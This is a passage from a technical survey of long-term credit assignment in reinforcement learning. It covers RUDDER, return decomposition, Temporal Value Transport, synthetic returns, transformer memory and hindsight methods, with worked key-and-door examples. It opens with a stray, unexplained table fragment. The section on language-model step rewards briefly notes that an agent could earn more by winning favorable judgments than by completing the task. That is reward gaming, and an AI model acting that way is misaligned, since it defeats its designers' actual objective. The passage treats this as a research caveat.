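| Trace-Back: RUDDER | 1,186 | 1,049 to 1,159 |
| Trace-Back: best form of reward shaping | 10,982 | 35,852 |
| Trace-Back: Q-learning with traces | 44,017 | 186,874 |

RUDDER needed about the same number of episodes at both delays, which is the main evidence that it removes the slowdown caused by delayed reward. The paper describes the speed-up over the other methods as exponential, but the speed-up in these results is milder. When the delay doubled, Monte Carlo learning needed about twice as many episodes, and Q-learning with traces needed roughly three to four times as many. The Trace-Back comparison leaves out Monte Carlo learning, which would solve the task very quickly according to the appendix.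 The reward-shaping methods used potentials built from RUDDER's own predictions, so their slowness shows how much learning slows when the late reward is left in place.

The remaining task, a grid with a time bomb, includes the paper's only comparison with planning. An agent that reaches the bomb has an even chance of a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode. Steps towards the bomb give a small negative reward, and steps away give a small positive one. RUDDER solved the task in far fewer episodes than Monte Carlo tree search, and the gap widened as the delay increased, up to about 14 steps.

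The search was weak because it had no learned value function or policy to guide it. It estimated the value of each new position by playing 100 games from there with random moves and averaging the results. From 14 steps away, with 21 moves per episode, only about one random game in a million reaches the bomb, so the search almost never reached the reward. RUDDER had a large advantage because, according to the appendix, it used the optimal redistribution in this task, which comes from the true Q-values, instead of one learned by an LSTM. With that redistribution, a step that improves the agent's chance of defusing the bomb earns credit immediately, even if the agent has never been near the bomb.

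So the experiment shows that good credit assignment beats blind search on one fixed problem. It provides little evidence about search with a learned value function, such as AlphaGo's. The right answer is also the same in every episode, as in the key task, so reusing a stored answer works as well as searching again.

### Fifty-two Atari games

On Atari games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO and trained both versions for 200 million frames, with three random seeds per game. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and PPO alone in 23. The paper highlights four games in which the reward comes long after the first action that helped to earn it:

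| Game | Delayed event | Delay in frames | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Striking the pins | 200 | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | Navigating the map | 122 | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | Finding treasure | 150 | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | Collecting divers | 272 | 1,616 | 4,770 |

In Bowling, the new rewards fell on the actions that steered the ball towards the pins, and in Venture they rose as the agent approached the treasure. The gain in Solaris is partly due to the baseline, whose score got worse during training. RUDDER's advantage in Solaris was 197% at the end of training, but 38% when averaged over all of training.

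In other Atari games, RUDDER sometimes scored much lower than PPO alone. Its final score was 23,367 in Gopher, against 102,916 for PPO, and 15,068 in Hero, against 32,383. Arjona-Medina and colleagues trace most failures to the LSTM, which produced spurious rewards in Hero, learned slowly in Breakout, and fitted only the first levels of Qbert. In Double Dunk it fell back into explaining away, perhaps because on Atari it received the current frame as well as the difference between frames.

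In the published reviews of *RUDDER* (NeurIPS 2019), one reviewer pointed out that the method lowered scores in a significant portion of the games, even though, in theory, redistributing rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Both can be true because the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will find an optimal policy. False rewards that cancel out over an episode can still mislead an agent while it learns.

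The Atari version also departs from the theory. Complete games were too long for the LSTM, so it trained on stretches of about 500 steps and used PPO's value function to estimate the reward after each one, which brings back bootstrapping for those later rewards. Gradients in the LSTM went back at most 128 steps. To limit the effect of bad predictions, the algorithm combined the original and redistributed rewards, and ignored the redistributed ones whenever the LSTM's final error exceeded a fifth of the largest possible error.

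Return decomposition also can't help an agent that has never received a reward, because if every episode returns zero, there is no return to decompose. The LSTM did not start training until the buffer held 32 samples with differing returns. Two of the eight parallel agents made long, random but cautious detours to find rewards. Both versions still scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, a game known to be hard to explore.

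### Simpler decompositions

Another NeurIPS reviewer called the work outstanding but worried that the engineering behind the Atari results would discourage others from using it. Much of the later work tries to assign credit similarly with simpler methods.

The simplest method divides an episode's return equally among its steps. The shares still sum to the return, so the guarantee on optimal policies holds, but the split adds no information about which steps caused the return. In the key task, the step that takes the key receives 1/101 of the episode's return, including 1/101 of the noise from the apples, so the agent learns no faster than it would from the return itself. In some experiments, RUDDER uses an equal split, but only to distribute the LSTM's remaining error.

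A more informative approach learns a reward for each state and action, $\hat r(s,a)$, so that the sum over an episode comes as close as possible to the return. For long episodes this is expensive, because every update has to evaluate every step. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) uses a random subset of the steps instead. If the subset $I$ contains $K$ of the episode's $T$ steps, the loss is

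$$\Big(G - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t \in I} \hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2$$

The scaled-up sum is right on average but varies with the choice of steps, and the squared loss penalises that variation. The penalty is smallest when all the steps of an episode have the same reward, so small subsets push the method towards dividing the return equally among the steps. With $K = 1$, the learned reward for a step is the average return of the episodes that contain it, divided by $T$.

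If the agent can see the key, this spreads the door's 10 points evenly over all the steps with the key, so they arrive after about 50 steps on average instead of 100. If the key is in the closed bag, only step 1 distinguishes episodes with the key from episodes without it. The learned advantage of taking the key is 0.1, and the other 9.9 points go to steps that look the same whether or not the agent took it.

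Fitting the sum also doesn't determine which step should get the reward. When the key is visible, a learned reward of 10 for taking it and a learned reward of 10 for reaching the door with it fit the returns equally well. This is the explaining-away problem again, and these methods lack RUDDER's remedy for it. They also lose the guarantee, because their rewards add up to the return only approximately. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) makes the same approximate assumption but replaces the least-squares fit with a statistical model in which the rewards of neighbouring steps can be correlated, as they are in simulated robot tasks.

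*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) replaces the LSTM for tasks where exploration almost never succeeds and the only good episodes are a few demonstrations, too few for an LSTM to learn from. It borrows a technique that biologists use to compare related proteins. The method lines up the demonstrations so that common events match, then summarises the result in a profile of which events usually come in which order. The agent earns credit as its own sequence of events comes to match the profile better. In Minecraft, where obtaining a diamond takes a long chain of tools and materials, the agent did mine one, "though not frequently". Like RUDDER, the method keeps the guarantee if a final correction makes up any difference from the true return. It avoids the need to find the reward by exploration only because the demonstrations already reach it.

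### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers extend the guarantee to new settings. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) proves that redistribution preserves the optimal policies when the agent observes only part of the state, as long as each episode's total reward stays the same. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides a team's reward over both steps and agents, and proves that the result is a form of potential-based shaping, which also preserves the optimal policies. It also proves that each agent's average policy update points in the same direction as it would without redistribution, so any speed-up must come from the size of the updates or from less noise in them.

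*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) redistributes reward using a graph of explanations. If an earlier event explains a reward, part of the reward moves to that event. If that event has its own explanation, part of its share moves further back, and the rest stays where it is. In the key task, the door's reward would move to the key, and some might then move to whatever led the agent to the key. The scheme conserves the total reward, so the undiscounted guarantee applies. But the policy optimizer may still discount after the redistribution, and then moving a reward earlier can change which policy is best, as in the example of the key with a 4-point penalty.

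Language models can also do part of the predictor's work. LaRe (2025) uses one to pick out meaningful factors in raw states and actions, and builds step rewards from them. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) has a language model judge each step against the agent's current subgoal, and uses both LaRe and RUDDER as baselines. Because a language model has learned from its training text that keys open doors, it could credit the key before the agent has ever reached the door, which RUDDER's LSTM cannot do. However, rewards based on such judgments are not guaranteed to add up to the actual return. Without a correction like RUDDER's, an agent could earn more by getting favorable judgments than by completing the task.

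*RREDCoT* (2026) applies the formula of Q-value differences to segments of a language model's reasoning.

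## Credit through memory and attention

RUDDER needs a second network, trained to predict returns, to assign credit. An agent with its own memory may be able to do part of this without one. When the key is in the closed bag, the agent can predict the reward at the door only by recalling whether it took the key, and this recall links the two steps. Temporal Value Transport (TVT), from Hung and colleagues, uses that link to credit the remembered step directly with the door's value.

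### An agent that looks things up

TVT runs on top of an agent whose memory is a table with one row per time step. At each step the agent compresses the current image, its last action and reward, and whatever it has just recalled into a list of 200 numbers, which it writes into the next row. To recall something, a recurrent network produces a query of the same length and a read strength β. The agent measures the similarity $c_j$ between the query and each row $j$, on a scale from −1 to 1, and gives the row a weight:

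$$w[j] = \frac{e^{\beta c_j}}{\sum_i e^{\beta c_i}}$$

It then reads the weighted average of the 50 best-matching rows. This operation is attention, which is also central to the transformers behind modern language models. A higher β puts more of the weight on the closest matches. At β = 2, a perfect match gets about seven times the weight of a row with similarity 0.

A reconstruction loss trains the agent to rebuild the image, action and reward from the 200 numbers, so that it stores details such as the colour of a wall before it receives any reward that depends on them. The loss covers only the present step, so it is unclear how much the agent learns about how its world changes.

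Hung and colleagues first tested this memory without TVT. In Passive Visual Match, the agent faces a coloured square for 5 seconds, collects apples in another room for 30 seconds, and then picks the matching colour from four squares. The right choice earns 10 points and a wrong one earns 1. The agent learned this with a discount factor of 0.96, which cuts the value of a reward 25 steps (less than two seconds) away by nearly two-thirds. At the start of the last phase, its reads pointed to the first few steps of the episode, when it had been facing the square. The agent did worse without the reconstruction loss, and little better than chance without the table. It needed roughly the same number of episodes to learn the task for delays from 0 to 60 seconds.

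No long-range credit is necessary here. The agent cannot avoid seeing the square, and the only decision that matters comes shortly before the reward.

### Sending the value back

In Active Visual Match, the square is somewhere in a pair of connected rooms, and the agent has to go and find it. Now an action in the first five seconds earns a reward half a minute later. TVT handles this by changing the recorded rewards after each episode, before the agent trains on them:

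1. The algorithm looks for strong reads. It ignores reads that point mainly to memories less than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps old, which is 25 steps at γ = 0.96, and marks each remaining stretch of steps in which β is above 2.
2. In each stretch, it picks the step $t'$ at which β was highest.
3. For every step $t$ more than 25 steps before $t'$, it adds a share of the later value to the reward: $r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}[t]\, V(s_{t'+1})$.
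4. The agent then trains on the altered rewards with ordinary policy gradient updates and λ-returns.

The value comes from step $t'+1$ because that is the first estimate to include what the agent recalled at $t'$. The algorithm applies the discount factor α, set to 0.9, once per transport, however many steps the transport spans. A small penalty on read strengths above 2 discourages needless reads.

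Suppose the agent in the key task pauses at the door, reads its memory of taking the key with a weight of 0.8, and then predicts a value of 10. TVT adds 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 points to the reward for step 1. If the agent left the key, the predicted value is 0 and TVT adds nothing. The agent needs about 11 episodes of each choice to detect a gap of 7.2 despite the noise from the apples, compared with more than 20,000 under ordinary discounting at 0.96. The remaining read weight of 0.2 adds up to 1.8 points to other steps, regardless of what the agent did in them.

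Value transport helps only once the agent can predict the door's reward. At first, the agent takes the key by chance in a few episodes. In those episodes, looking up the key at the door improves its prediction, so it learns to do the lookup, which then triggers transport. In Active Visual Match, the read strength crossed the threshold for transport before the agent's scores rose.

Transport therefore depends on the agent needing its memory. If the agent could see at the door that it was holding the key, it would have little reason to read the earlier step. This is another form of RUDDER's explaining-away problem. TVT also sends back the whole predicted value, not just the part that the remembered step earned. If the room behind the door held another 50 points that the agent would collect in any case, and the agent read strongly only when it had the key, taking the key would receive 43 points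 of credit.

### What transport taught the agents

In Active Visual Match with apples worth five points each, TVT was the only method that learned to look for the square. The same memory agent without TVT scored about 4.5, above the 3.25 for random guessing, because it sometimes saw the square by accident. TVT even learned faster than that agent did when the apples were worth nothing, and it still worked when the apple phase lasted 60 seconds.

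In the original Key-to-Door task, the agent has 5 seconds to find a key in two connected rooms, then 30 seconds to collect apples, and then reaches a locked door with 10 points behind it. Only TVT learned to fetch the key reliably. An LSTM agent with almost no discounting could also learn to do so when the apples added little variance to the return, but it got steadily worse as Hung and colleagues raised that variance from 25 to 361. In the first phase, the return that TVT used for training varied nearly a hundred times less than the undiscounted return. The TVT agent did as well with a blue key as with a black one, so its memory lookups did not depend on the key resembling the door.

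A longer task had two delays. The agent had to take a key, collect apples, open a door to see a coloured square, collect apples again, and then pick the matching colour. TVT solved it by transporting value from the final choice to the sight of the square, and from there to the key. Because each transport reduces the value by only 10%, the agent's value estimates rose by similar amounts at both early stages. The other agents ignored the key.

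Temporal Value Transport (TVT) can also hurt performance. In tasks that need memory but no long-range credit, irrelevant memory reads send value to steps that did not contribute to the reward, and TVT scored somewhat lower than the plain memory agent on one or two of the three control tasks. Hung and colleagues found that the mechanism never triggered in Montezuma's Revenge, which is consistent with it working only once the agent has already reached some reward.

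### Exploring before any reward

In the Latent Information Acquisition task, three unfamiliar objects stand in a room. When the agent touches one, it disappears and the screen flashes green or red, with no reward. The agent then collects apples for 30 seconds, after which the same objects return in new positions. Touching an object that produced a green flash now adds 20 points, and touching one that produced a red flash subtracts 10. Agents without TVT touched everything in the last phase and averaged 15 points, half the average possible for an agent that knew every colour. In the first phase they usually drifted into the same corner and touched about one object. Agents with TVT learned to sweep the six places where objects could stand, usually touched all three, and later distinguished the good ones from the bad.

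A habit is enough to explain the sweep, although it resembles planning because the agent collects information that it will use half a minute later. In earlier episodes, transport had raised the reward for touching objects, and the same sweep works in every episode even though the objects change. TVT alters rewards only during training and gives the agent no model for simulating future steps. Hung and colleagues did not test for internal lookahead, and they describe TVT as less model-based than human thinking is often held to be. The sweep is not evidence of planning as Bush and colleagues define it, because an agent can seek information long before using it without predicting that use.

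The agent's actions at the end of the episode depend on what it saw earlier, so a fixed habit of approaching particular objects would fail. But the agent can choose what to do by looking up each object's colour in memory, without working through possible futures.

### Synthetic returns

TVT cannot split a reward among several causes, because it has no model of how much each earlier step contributed. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, learn such a model by regression. At every step, their agent predicts the current reward from the current state and from all the states it has stored so far in the episode, and minimises

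$$\Big(r_t - g(s_t)\sum_{k<t} c(s_k) - b(s_t)\Big)^2$$

The term $b(s_t)$ is the part of the reward predicted from the current state alone. Each past state contributes an amount $c(s_k)$, and the gate $g(s_t)$, a number between 0 and 1, scales the past contributions at this step. In the key task, the gate should stay near 0 among the apples, whose rewards don't depend on the past, and open at the door. If the agent takes the key half the time and fits $b$ first, $b$ at the door becomes 5, the average reward there. The contribution $c$ then becomes +5 for taking the key and −5 for leaving it, the same credit that RUDDER's optimal redistribution gives. The equation for the reward at the door does not include the noise from the apples.

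The function $c$ takes only one state as input, so once the agent has learned $c$, it can compute the credit as soon as it picks up the key. Raposo and colleagues call this credit a synthetic return, and they train the agent on a weighted sum of the synthetic return and the real reward. Unlike TVT, a synthetic return doesn't need the key and the door in the same stretch of training data. It predicts a future effect and leaves out unrelated rewards, but it is closer to a value function than to a plan because it gives one number per state.

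Raposo and colleagues added synthetic returns to IMPALA, a standard agent that combines policy gradients with a learned value function, and tested whether they could fully replace Bellman backups. In the test, the agent moves left or right along a chain of 17 states for ten steps, then gets a reward of 1 if it visited a trigger state seven steps to the right of the start. Random moves reach that state in 0.8% of episodes. The researchers set the discount factor to zero just before the reward, so no value could pass back from the reward to any move. As expected, IMPALA without synthetic returns failed. The agent with synthetic returns solved the task, and its learned credit spiked at the trigger state.

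In a version of the game Catch, the agent tries to catch 20 falling balls, one after another, and receives all its points at the end. With synthetic returns, it learned to catch all 20 within 60 million steps, compared with an average of 13 after 200 million steps without them. The synthetic return jumped at each catch and dipped slightly at each miss. The result was similar in a small grid version of Key-to-Door, where the credit spiked when the agent took the key.

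The largest test was Atari Skiing, where the penalties for missed gates arrive together at the end of the episode. The agent trained on synthetic returns alone, and its best run reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps. The best run of DeepMind's Agent57, the first deep reinforcement learning agent to reach that level in Skiing, needed 43.5 billion. Raposo and colleagues put the improvement at 25 times, but they report that results varied substantially between runs and settings.

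The method assumes that past states matter at only one later point in an episode, and it does not account for how often the agent visited a state. As with the simpler return decompositions, when several states predict the same reward, the loss does not determine which one gets the credit.

Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* that adding synthetic returns to the real reward could count the same reward twice. Suppose there is no discounting, picking up the key carries a penalty of 15 points, and the door later gives 10. Taking the key loses 5 points overall, but an agent that also received a synthetic return of 10 for the key would take it. RUDDER avoids this by removing the late reward. TVT, like synthetic returns, keeps the late reward, but at γ = 0.96 discounting shrinks it so much over the delay that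 the double counting hardly matters.

### Having attention is not the same as assigning credit

Other methods use attention weights more directly. Johan Ferret and colleagues (2020) train a transformer to predict rewards and treat its attention weights as a proxy for credit, to help transfer what an agent has learned to new tasks. Sparse attentive backtracking, a method for training recurrent networks, uses attention to pass gradients from a late error directly to the earlier states the network attended to. Hung and colleagues note that such gradients would not train an agent's choice of actions. The gradients improve what the network represents about an earlier step, which is useful only if the agent was already doing the right thing at that step.

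The same distinction applies to any agent built on a transformer. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, define two lengths to separate the abilities. A task's memory length is the smallest number of recent steps that predicts the next reward and observation as well as the full history does. Its credit assignment length measures how long a good choice takes to pay off. For a given history $h$, it is the smallest $n$ for which a best action $a^*$ earns more over the next $n$ steps than any worse action $a'$:

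$$G_n(h, a^*) > G_n(h, a')$$

Here $G_n$ is the expected sum of the next $n$ rewards. The length for a whole task is the longest such wait that an optimal policy meets, taking the optimal policy for which this is shortest. In the key task it is 101, because taking the key makes no difference to the rewards until step 101. Ni and colleagues estimated these lengths for many existing tests:

| Task | Memory needed to act well | Memory needed to predict rewards and observations | Credit assignment length |
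|---|---|---|---|
| Passive Visual Match | Whole episode | Whole episode | At most 18 steps |
| Active Visual Match | Whole episode | Whole episode | Whole episode |
| Key-to-Door (grid version) | Short | Whole episode | Whole episode |
| Catch with delayed reward | 1 step | Whole episode | Whole episode |

In the Key-to-Door task, the agent needs little memory to act, but it must remember much earlier events to predict the reward. Making that prediction leads the TVT agent to read its memory of the step where it picked up the key.

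Ni and colleagues built two T-shaped mazes to separate memory length from credit assignment length. In the passive maze, a sign at the start shows whether the goal is to the left or right of a distant junction. The agent loses a little reward each time it fails to move along the corridor, so the credit assignment length is 1 while the memory length is the whole episode. In the active maze, the sign is one step behind the starting point. Going back to read it doesn't affect the reward until the junction, so both lengths span the whole episode. An agent that never reads the sign can still guess the right direction half the time.

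The transformer agent solved the passive maze at every length up to 1,500 steps, while an LSTM agent began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at a credit assignment length of 250. Results were similar in the grid version of Key-to-Door. The transformer had an advantage at lengths around 100, and adding layers helped up to about that length but not beyond it. Four layers did no better than two.

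Ni and colleagues conclude that credit assignment was the bottleneck, since the transformer could remember the sign for 1,500 steps and could reach the junction. Attention carried information from the sign to the junction, but to learn to step back at the start, the agent also needed value to pass from the junction back to that first action. Its algorithm, a form of Q-learning, still did this through Bellman backups, one step at a time. When training corrects the estimate at the junction, the gradient can pass through attention to the stored memory of the first step, but it only changes how the network encodes what it saw there. *Memo* (2025) describes this kind of gradient as a benefit of attention for credit assignment, which is true for learning what to store. TVT also turns the attention weight into a reward for the earlier action.

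The credit assignment length does not measure noise, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge, so it is the same whether the delay is full of apples or empty. Their transformers were also small compared with language models, with at most four layers.

### From 2023 to 2026

*AMAGO* (2023), which trained a transformer agent to adapt to new tasks, also found no significant improvement in the active maze, and argues that the choice of sequence model does not affect credit assignment through backups. Later results suggest that this claim is too strong. In *MATE*, Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) replaced attention with a running sum, in which each step adds its encoding to a single memory vector. In corridors of 200 to 600 steps, a transformer solved the passive maze but scored lower in the active one, as before. The summed memory kept its performance in both, and an LSTM matched it up to 400 steps.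 The summed memory may do well because the sign's contribution to the sum stays the same at every later step, which may help values pass from one step to the next. However, Hwang and colleagues changed the maze's states and rewards and report the better of two runs, so their scores are not comparable with those from 2023.

An agent with enough memory can still fail, even when it has nothing to search for. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a transformer agent whose context covered the entire episode had a low success rate in a maze of repeated corridors. The paper suggests that sparse reward made training unstable, since the same agent did well on a task with regular rewards and penalties.

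Other work makes choosing what to remember one of the agent's actions. In *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025), the agent has a small, fixed number of memory slots and learns from reward which observation to discard at each step. In the passive maze it needs only two slots, one for the sign and one for the current view, however long the corridor is. This saves memory and computation but creates a new credit problem, because a decision to keep the sign is rewarded only at the junction.

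Strauss and colleagues propose crediting an observation with its value of information, which is how much it improves the agent's later decisions. In Active Visual Match, seeing the square raises the expected reward at the end from 3.25 to 10, so looking for it would receive 6.75 in credit. TVT would send back most of the 10. Strauss and colleagues would estimate the value of information by hiding the observation from recorded episodes and comparing the values with and without it. The result is a proven lower bound on the value of the action that obtained the information, so it does not overshoot if the estimates are exact. The rule would not credit taking the key, because that changes the world and not just what the agent knows. They have not yet implemented the rule.

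Memory systems for AI agents store notes from past tasks and retrieve them for new ones, which raises the related problem of working out which notes helped. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) scores each note by the average reward that follows its retrieval, but warns that this score does not measure what the note caused, especially when the agent retrieves several at once. TVT's read weights have the same weakness, because the agent learns them to make good predictions and choices, and a memory can help predict a reward without having helped to earn it. Two other methods from 2026 try to separate individual contributions. Memory-R2 reruns parts of a task to see what a memory operation changed, and MemQ passes value back through the chain of notes used to make a useful one.

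## Hindsight models and how much of the world a credit model must know

Hindsight methods estimate how much an action contributed to an outcome by comparing the probability that the agent takes the action in general with the probability that it took the action given that the outcome followed. If the two are equal, the action made no difference to the outcome.

### Reasoning back from a later state

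Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, define the hindsight distribution $h_k(a \mid s, s')$ as the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it was in state $s'$ $k$ steps later. Bayes' rule connects it to the policy:

$$\frac{h_k(a \mid s, s')}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(s_{t+k}=s' \mid s_t=s,\, a_t=a)}{P(s_{t+k}=s' \mid s_t=s)}$$

The ratio is the factor by which taking the action changes the chance of reaching $s'$. Their main theorem uses it to weight each later reward:

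$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid s, s_{t+k})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\; r_{t+k}\Big]$$

The average covers every episode in which the agent follows its usual policy from $s$, whichever action it took first. An ordinary Monte Carlo estimate of $Q(s,a)$ can use only the episodes that began with $a$.

This example counts only the door's reward in the key-and-door task, for an agent that takes the key half the time. An agent at the door with the key must have taken it, so $h = 1$ for taking the key and the ratio is $1 / 0.5 = 2$. For leaving the key, the ratio is 0. The door's 10 points therefore count as 20 towards taking the key and 0 towards leaving it. In the other half of the episodes, the door gives no reward. The average reward at the door is 5 before reweighting. After reweighting, the averages are 10 for taking the key and 0 for leaving it,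 which are the correct Q-values.

The same formula can remove irrelevant rewards. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the state, and a reward whose ratio is 1 cancels out of that difference. With the key in the closed bag, the ratio is 1 at every apple step, so the apples add no noise. But the agent must be able to see at the end whether it picked up the key, for example because the door is open. If the door looked the same either way, the ratio there would also be 1 and the key would get no credit.

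The agent learns $h$ by training a classifier on its own episodes to predict the action taken in an earlier state, given that state and a later one. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on three small problems, with 100 runs of each. In one, the agent loses a point for every step along a chain, and at each state it can either continue or jump straight to the goal. An agent that rarely jumps gets little direct evidence about jumping. The hindsight agent credits the jump each time it reaches the goal, even by the long route, because a jump is a likely explanation for being there. It switched to the shortcut faster than a standard policy gradient agent. Another problem resembles the key in the closed bag, with random noise instead of apples. State-based hindsight performed best as the noise increased.

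One of those successes has little to do with the theory. In the closed-bag problem, some agents used returns of only three steps and then bootstrapped from a middle state that reveals nothing about the first choice. The learned hindsight model helped there, although an exact one should not have. Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute this to the classifier learning faster than the policy. When the policy wrongly favoured the bad action, the classifier overstated that preference, and the low value of the middle state then pushed the policy away from that action.

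Hindsight models can also condition on the return instead of a state. If $h_z(a \mid s, G)$ is the probability of the action given the return $G$, the advantage is the average of $(1 - \pi/h_z)\,G$ over episodes that begin with the action. The agent then needs no value function, but it has to learn how noise affects returns. In the key task, a return of 275 makes it only 59% likely that the agent took the key. If the agent takes the key and gets that return, the key receives about 42 points of credit, although its true advantage is 5. The formula also assumes that every action could have produced every return. Without the apples, only taking the key can lead to a return of 10. The formula then gives the right advantage for taking the key, 5, but gives 0 instead of −5 for leaving it.

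### Why the later state is often the wrong evidence

Hindsight credit was hard to use with neural networks. Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a direct version barely made progress on Atari games. The classifier learned too slowly, its errors could make the policy collapse when returns were negative, and the updates were noisy. They built the policy's own probabilities into the classifier, so it had to learn only a correction, and replaced the rewards with one-step TD errors. The new version beat a standard actor-critic agent on many games where credit is hard to assign and the classifier could be accurate, such as BeamRider.

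Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023), in *Hindsight-DICE*, found a similar instability in the return-based version. When they combined it with PPO, the estimated ratios varied widely during training, and clipping them between 0 and 1 gave stable but poor results. They instead estimated the ratio indirectly with three learned models, one of which predicts the distribution of returns.

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, identify a problem that better training would not solve. Suppose the agent can see that it holds the key. Every state in the orchard then reveals the choice at step 1, so the ratio for taking the key is 2 at each apple step. Every apple counts double towards taking the key, and the noise returns. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if each sequence of actions leads to a distinct state, state-based hindsight gives the same update as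 the simplest policy gradient method. Camera images come close to this condition, because almost any action slightly changes the later picture.

Their method, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), replaces the later state with an encoding $u$ of the rewarding outcome:

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{P(a_t = a \mid s_t = s,\, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

The simplest encoding is the size of the reward. A reward of 10 comes only when the agent has the key, so its coefficient is +1 for taking the key and −1 for leaving it. Apple rewards of 5 are equally common with and without the key, so their coefficient is 0, even though the agent can see the key. The average credit over episodes is +5 for taking the key and −5 for leaving it, as in RUDDER's optimal redistribution.

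The policy update is unbiased if the coefficients are exact and the encoding contains everything about the state and action that matters for the reward. Meulemans and colleagues compare the variance of encodings that meet the second condition in a simplified case, where the only reward comes at the last step and the agent learns only its first choice. They prove that the less information an encoding contains about earlier actions, the lower the variance. Among these encodings, the reward itself gives the lowest variance and the full state gives the highest, though still no higher than the simple policy gradient.

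The classifier can have trouble learning from the reward value alone. If the door gave 5 points, like an apple, an episode with the key would contain 50.5 5-point rewards on average, and one without it 49.5. The classifier would have to learn that a 5-point reward makes it 50.5% likely that the agent took the key. A second version of COCOA therefore uses features from a network trained to predict rewards, which can distinguish a treasure from an apple. When Meulemans and colleagues gave the treasure the same value as one of the apples, the reward-based version got noticeably worse, but the feature-based version still did well.

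The test was a one-dimensional key-to-door task with 100 steps between key and door. With exact coefficients, reward-based COCOA solved it almost immediately, as did an agent that knew the true Q-values. Both kinds of hindsight agent barely beat the simple policy gradient. When neural networks had to learn everything, COCOA still needed the fewest episodes. It beat even an agent that learned Q-values, because Q-values include the apple rewards and the coefficients do not. As the distance between key and door grew, COCOA's performance stayed fairly stable while every other method's declined.

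### Separating skill from luck

Another way to reduce noise is to estimate how lucky an episode was and subtract the luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who plays football badly with strangers but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. A simple policy gradient would reinforce everything Alice did. A baseline fixed before the game would not help, because Alice could not know how good Megan was. After the game Alice knows, and she can include Megan's skill in the baseline because it did not depend on how Alice played.

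Their method learns a summary $\Phi_t$ of what happened after step $t$ and uses the policy update

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big[G_t - V(s_t, \Phi_t)\big]$$

This is unbiased if $\Phi_t$ is independent of the action given the state, and the bracketed term then has no higher variance than with an ordinary baseline. In the key task, a good $\Phi_1$ is the number of points from apples. Given that number, the expected return is the apple points plus 5, so the bracket is always +5 with the key and −5 without it. The agent could therefore tell from one episode which way to adjust.

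If $\Phi_1$ also revealed whether the door had opened, the baseline would equal the return, the bracket would always be 0, and the agent would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues call this a form of learned helplessness. To prevent it, they train a classifier to predict the action from $\Phi_t$, and train the network that computes $\Phi_t$ to make that prediction uninformative. In practice, $\Phi_t$ is never fully independent of the action. In a simple one-step problem, heavy noise badly hurt the ordinary policy gradient but barely affected their method. With very little noise, their method did worse than the ordinary policy gradient because it attributed some of the reward to chance.

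They then used a grid version of Key-to-Door with ten apples, each worth 1 or 10 points at random, and a door worth 1 point. Their agent learned to open the door reliably, while a standard actor-critic needed about three billion steps to open it 80% of the time. When every apple was worth 1 point, their agent and the actor-critic both solved the task, but the two hindsight agents of Harutyunyan and colleagues struggled with the apples as well as the door.

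In a harder test, each episode mixed choices from up to six small tasks, and the reward for a choice came in a later room. The new agent solved all the tasks within 500 million steps, while the actor-critic had learned only the tasks with large rewards after two billion. A useful summary here would contain the rewards from all the other tasks in the episode, so the agent could subtract them.

### Replaying the episode with different actions

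In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (July 2026), Li, Lee and Bareinboim argue that these methods still judge each action in isolation and miss the effect of actions taken together. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a group's winnings by giving each player the average amount that player adds over all the orders in which the group could have assembled. Here the players are the actions of one episode. To find what a set of actions added, the method replays the episode in a simulator, replaces those actions with new samples from the policy, and compares the returns.

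Suppose the agent has to take the key and then choose to open the door for 10 points, and does each half the time. In one episode it does both. Redrawing either action alone lowers the expected return by 5 points, and redrawing both lowers it by 7.5. The Shapley value gives each action 3.75. RUDDER's optimal credit would be 2.5 for the key and 5 for opening the door, because the expected return rises from 2.5 to 5 and then to 10. Both methods assign 7.5 points in total, but the Shapley division doesn't depend on which action came last.

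Li and colleagues prove that training on these credits leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the credits depend on the policy used to redraw the actions. In a small grid where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, a random replacement policy spread the credit almost evenly over all 13 steps. A replacement policy that could already reach the goal assigned no credit to the steps after the door, since it would have taken them anyway.

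To reduce noise, the replay reuses the original episode's random events, but only while it remains in the same states at the same steps. If the agent can see the key, replacing the choice at step 1 changes every later state, so the simulator draws new apples and the comparison includes the noise from both sets. Li and colleagues acknowledge that noise cancels less once a replay diverges.

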